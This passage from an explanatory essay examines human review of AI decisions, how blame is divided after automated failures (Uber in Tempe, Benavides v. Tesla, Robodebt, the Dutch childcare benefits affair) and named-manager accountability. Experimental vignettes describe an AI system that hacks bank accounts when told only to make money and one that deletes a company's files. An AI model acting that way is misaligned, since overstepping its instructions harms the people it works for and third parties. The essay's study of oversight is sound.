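The measure has limits even as an account of influence. It assumes that the system and the reviewer behave consistently, so it works poorly for a model that keeps learning. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the measure, calls the work an initial step. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot settle who caused a particular one. The lender's reviewer might have a share of 0.07 overall, but an override would certainly have prevented this refusal. A share of 0.07 also does not mean that the reviewer deserves 7% of the blame.

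### What improves a review

Checking everything is often a poor use of a reviewer's time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was prone to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may keep reviewers motivated but leaves the hard cases unchecked.

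The experts also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a chance to contribute something of their own, and colleagues to consult. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing at important points, rotating overseers before they tire, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep practising the underlying skill.

It is less certain whether reviewers should see the system's output before or after forming their own view. Sterz and colleagues suggested that reviewers form their own view first. But at Jobindex, the most balanced lists came from recruiters who saw the AI's suggestions first and then ran their own searches. Whether reviewers do some independent work may matter more than when they do it.

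### What a deployer would have to measure

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework in which an organisation specifies the task, its risks and the outcomes that matter. In its hiring example, the main risk is that the system underrates applicants' suitability, and one of the outcomes is how well the people hired perform. But an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that it is unclear how anyone could prove that an AI system did not influence a human decision. Ordinary records therefore cannot show how many errors reviewers miss.

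A lender can find out whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing test files with known errors into their normal work, then removing those files before anyone acts on the decisions. Bengio and colleagues mention similar tests, called "reliance drills". The lender would need to count both the errors reviewers catch and the sound decisions they overturn. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of those but also overturn 1% of the sound refusals. They would correct 6 mistakes and make about 10 new ones. The review would do more good than harm only if a wrong refusal were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong approval.

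A handful of test files is too few to measure reliably how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers caught 6 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. If they caught 60 of 200, the range would narrow to about 24% to 37%. The lender should also report different kinds of error separately, because reviewers could catch nearly every typing mistake and almost no mismatched records, and an average would not show the difference. It should repeat the tests every few months, including some without the AI's recommendation, to see whether reviewers are losing their skills.

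Finally, the lender should compare its reviewers' results with those of the model alone. If reviewers still miss most mismatched records, adding a second reviewer who sees the same screen would do little good. The lender could instead have its software compare the addresses, and ask the reviewers to investigate the files where the addresses differ.

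## Who is blamed and who answers in practice

A reviewer who misses an error is the easiest person to blame for it, because the reviewer's name is on the file, while the people who designed the screen, set the pace or bought the model are harder to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In her comparison, the operator protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

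If the lender dismissed its reviewer over the wrongly refused loan and kept the pace at 40 seconds a file, that would be a clear example. Real cases are usually less clear, because the person who takes the blame has often done something wrong too.

### The safety operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving system, and a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

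*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late for the braking it was designed to do. Uber had ruled out emergency braking in that situation and relied on the operator instead. Vasquez, the operator, was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

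The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But it described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that usually works. Uber had not done enough to recognise or guard against this risk. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. When Volvo simulated the crash with those systems working, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

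Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone while she looked at a messaging program Uber's staff used for work. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee in the car.

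Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had one main task and the means to do it, so under Dennis Thompson's test for officials, she fell short of what her position required. But Uber gave her a task that people are known to do badly, and removed safeguards that could have made up for a lapse. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the actions of both the operator and the system were symptoms of a deeper problem, Uber's safety culture (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019).

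Only one employee was punished, but Uber also faced consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona and made the Volvo's safety systems available again during tests. Uber also had to explain itself publicly during the NTSB's investigation, though the NTSB does not assign legal fault.

### A driver and a manufacturer in Florida

A Florida case ended differently, even though the driver had done more to cause the crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

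McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists while supporting Tesla:

- software to stop drivers using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
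- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. Tesla also said that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

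In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million it owes. Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in $243 Million Autopilot Crash Case* (2026) points out that the jurors punished only Tesla. McGee had already settled and was not on trial, so this doesn't show that they thought he deserved no punishment.

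Tesla's strongest objection is to the punitive damages. Florida law allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and a state appeals court had refused to allow them in an earlier Autopilot case, partly because the system met industry standards. The trial judge upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. If Tesla wins only on punitive damages, it will still have to pay for a third of the harm.

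Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that a pre-trial ruling mentions a 2016 advertisement in which Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver’s seat is only there for legal reasons". A company that tells customers this and then argues in court that the driver was fully in charge comes close to creating a moral crumple zone. But the advertisement does not show what McGee believed, and he was pressing the accelerator.

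The two cases ended differently more because of the kind of proceedings than because of who had more control. McGee was partly driving the car and Vasquez was only supervising one, yet the company paid in his case and only the operator was punished in hers. A prosecutor has to choose whom to charge and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it is easier to prove one person's guilt with a video of her looking down than a company's guilt from its safety culture. Injured people can sue everyone who contributed, and have a good reason to include whoever can pay.

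The Florida verdict is also unusual. Many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled, and Tesla turned down an offer to settle this one for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). We can't tell from one verdict how juries would have divided the blame in the others.

### The missing crash data

*Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how data on what the car detected went missing and was later recovered. Otherwise, the jury might never have seen it. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing data from its cameras and other systems, then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company probably deleted the copy on its central database too. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

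For years Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes, he found the data in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had had the data on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any attempt to hide evidence. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla's failure to hand over the data was intentional, but ordered the company to pay for recovering it.

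The recovered data showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. Both sides used the data, the plaintiffs to argue that the car should have warned McGee and Tesla to argue that he would have had time to react if he had been looking. Both arguments can be right, but a warning less than two seconds before the impact might not have helped a man searching for his phone. The plaintiffs' case is therefore stronger on features that could have acted earlier, such as a camera that detected he wasn't watching the road.

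The log showed what the car detected, but the jury still had to decide what Tesla should have built. The dispute over the missing data may have affected that decision. Thadani and Siddiqui quote someone familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed the dispute had a significant impact on the verdict, and Tesla has asked for a new trial partly because the jury heard about it. If the jurors punished Tesla for how it handled the data, part of the verdict was for failing to account for the crash rather than for its part in causing it.

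### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments, unlike real cases, can vary one detail at a time. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a company's files, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

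At first, 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. What happened to that fault afterwards depends on what we compare it with. One participant's answers in a case about a leaked manuscript show the difference:

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer took over all the AI system's fault | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
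| If everyone's share rose in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant shifted fault to the victim and the user by either standard, and reduced the deployer's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's own share of fault, the compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000, although the victim's conduct was the same.

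Participants blamed the AI system in 97 of the 389 answers that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. In 73% of these 97, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than if the deployer had absorbed all of the system's share. In 27%, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than if the system's share had been divided among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame unfairly, because someone who scales up every share may have no view about who should answer for the machine. It represents 26 answers, or about 7% of the total, so most of these jurors did not shift blame this way, though it would still be expensive for a victim in one of those cases.

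Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but it would not restore money that victims lose because the jury has shifted blame to them.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants, of how people judge someone in a position like that of the lender's reviewer. In each study, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that handled loan applications. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the description did not indicate which member had caused it. Participants rated a human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, even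 when they imagined being the human member themselves.

The results best fitted the explanation that participants thought the AI system had less freedom to act as it chose. That is a reasonable view of software, and if only one member of a team can be responsible, that member's share should perhaps increase. But increasing it is unfair when the human could not have caught the mistake. Participants had no information about whether the human could have, and neither would a colleague who saw only the lender's refusal and the reviewer's name. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, though the effect appeared in all four studies.

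People sometimes blame an AI system more than its user. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user told an AI system to make money, and the system hacked bank accounts. On average, participants rated the system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the system's at 47.

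These results are compatible, because in both sets of studies people blamed whoever seemed to have made the choice. But Carro and Lagnado also found that people judged humans and machines differently. When an AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants saw the human as more of a cause than they had seen the AI system when the roles were reversed. Participants also saw the user as less of a cause when the story included the system's developer. Blame therefore depends partly on who appears in the story. If an internal report on the refused loan mentioned only the model and the reviewer, the reviewer would probably look worse than if the report also described the manager's targets.

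### Robodebt

In public administration, the affected person may have to answer for the system's mistake before anyone else does. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. The system divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she had no income. The system would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and calculate a debt. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips that were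 years old. The scheme raised false debts against more than 400,000 people.

The scheme was simple enough to understand. In 2014, before it began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income this way was not consistent with the law. Officials did not put that advice before the cabinet. A tribunal later ruled against some of the debts, but the government did not appeal, so the rulings attracted little attention. In 2018 a law firm drafted further unfavourable advice, which the department left as a draft. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, when a recipient challenged a debt in the Federal Court.

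A royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to cabinet, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It also criticised senior officials and referred some people to other bodies in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. It could punish only those who still worked for the public service, and they received reprimands, fines or demotions. The national anti-corruption commission declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

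Robodebt is not a typical moral crumple zone, because the front-line staff who processed the debts were not the main people publicly blamed. If anyone absorbed the impact, it was the recipients. The case also counts against the idea that a responsibility gap explains why so few people face consequences. Several people knew enough to stop the scheme, but finding out what each of them had known took years, and by then the available penalties no longer applied to some of them.

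### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in claiming childcare benefits. Many had to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases and gave benefit claims a risk score. One factor in the score was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Staff then checked the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these staff were not told why a claim's score was high. They saw only the number, and could suspect fraud simply because it was high.

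The model caused only part of the disaster. Officials also investigated groups of parents who used the same childminding agencies, and the authority and the courts read the law to mean that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small error. Even a perfectly fair model would have sent some families into that process.

As in Australia, someone had given a warning. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not learn of it for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

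The whole government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte remained as caretaker prime minister, won the election and formed another government with the same four parties. One minister left immediately, and the Labour Party leader, who had been social affairs minister during part of the affair, stepped down as leader. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, because the state is largely immune from prosecution and they saw no sign of crimes by individual officials. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality, but the money stayed within the state.

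The government's resignation was a serious political consequence, but it treated everyone in the cabinet alike, which is Mark Bovens's objection to collective responsibility. It did not establish which official had approved the use of nationality or who had decided to set Palmen's advice aside.

### Naming someone in advance

One remedy is to decide in advance who will answer if something goes wrong. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by saying they did not know what was happening or that decisions had been collective. Britain introduced the senior managers regime for banks in 2016 and extended it to most other financial firms, including consumer lenders, in 2019.

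Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. Liability is not strict, because a regulator can take action against a manager only if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

A case at the British bank TSB suggests how this might work for bought-in AI. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by another company in its group, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure the bank examined them properly. If our lender were British, its head of operations could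 face similar questions about why nobody had asked the developer whether the model could detect a mismatched record, and why reviewers had so little time.

The fine on Abarca was tiny compared with the £48.65 million that TSB had to pay. Such penalties against individuals have been rare, so there are few decided cases to show what reasonable steps are. Their rarity does not prove that the regime has failed, since managers who fear a penalty may take more care and never face one.

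Naming someone could also create a moral crumple zone higher up. If the lender's board made a manager responsible for the model but refused to pay for more reviewers, the manager would have responsibility without power. The reasonable-steps test offers some protection, provided the manager asked for the money and kept a record of the refusal. Naming someone is also not enough by itself, since everyone could already identify the heads of Australia's departments, yet the officials who received legal warnings did not pass them on. A named manager would have needed a duty to pass on unfavourable advice, and a penalty that still applied after leaving the job.

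The regime would help the wrongly refused applicant more than the night-shift worker. A regulator could ask whether the lender broke a rule on accurate data or fair treatment. In the night-shift worker's case, everyone took care, so there might be no breach for a manager to answer for.

British regulators have not created a separate senior role for AI. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee called for guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before relying on AI. The same month, the Financial Conduct Authority launched the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, into the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, including how rules on personal accountability should work as systems act with less human involvement. Managers can be expected to know who monitors a model that keeps learning for changes in its scores, how often that person checks, and whether that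 person has the authority to switch it off, but not to predict each of the model's decisions.
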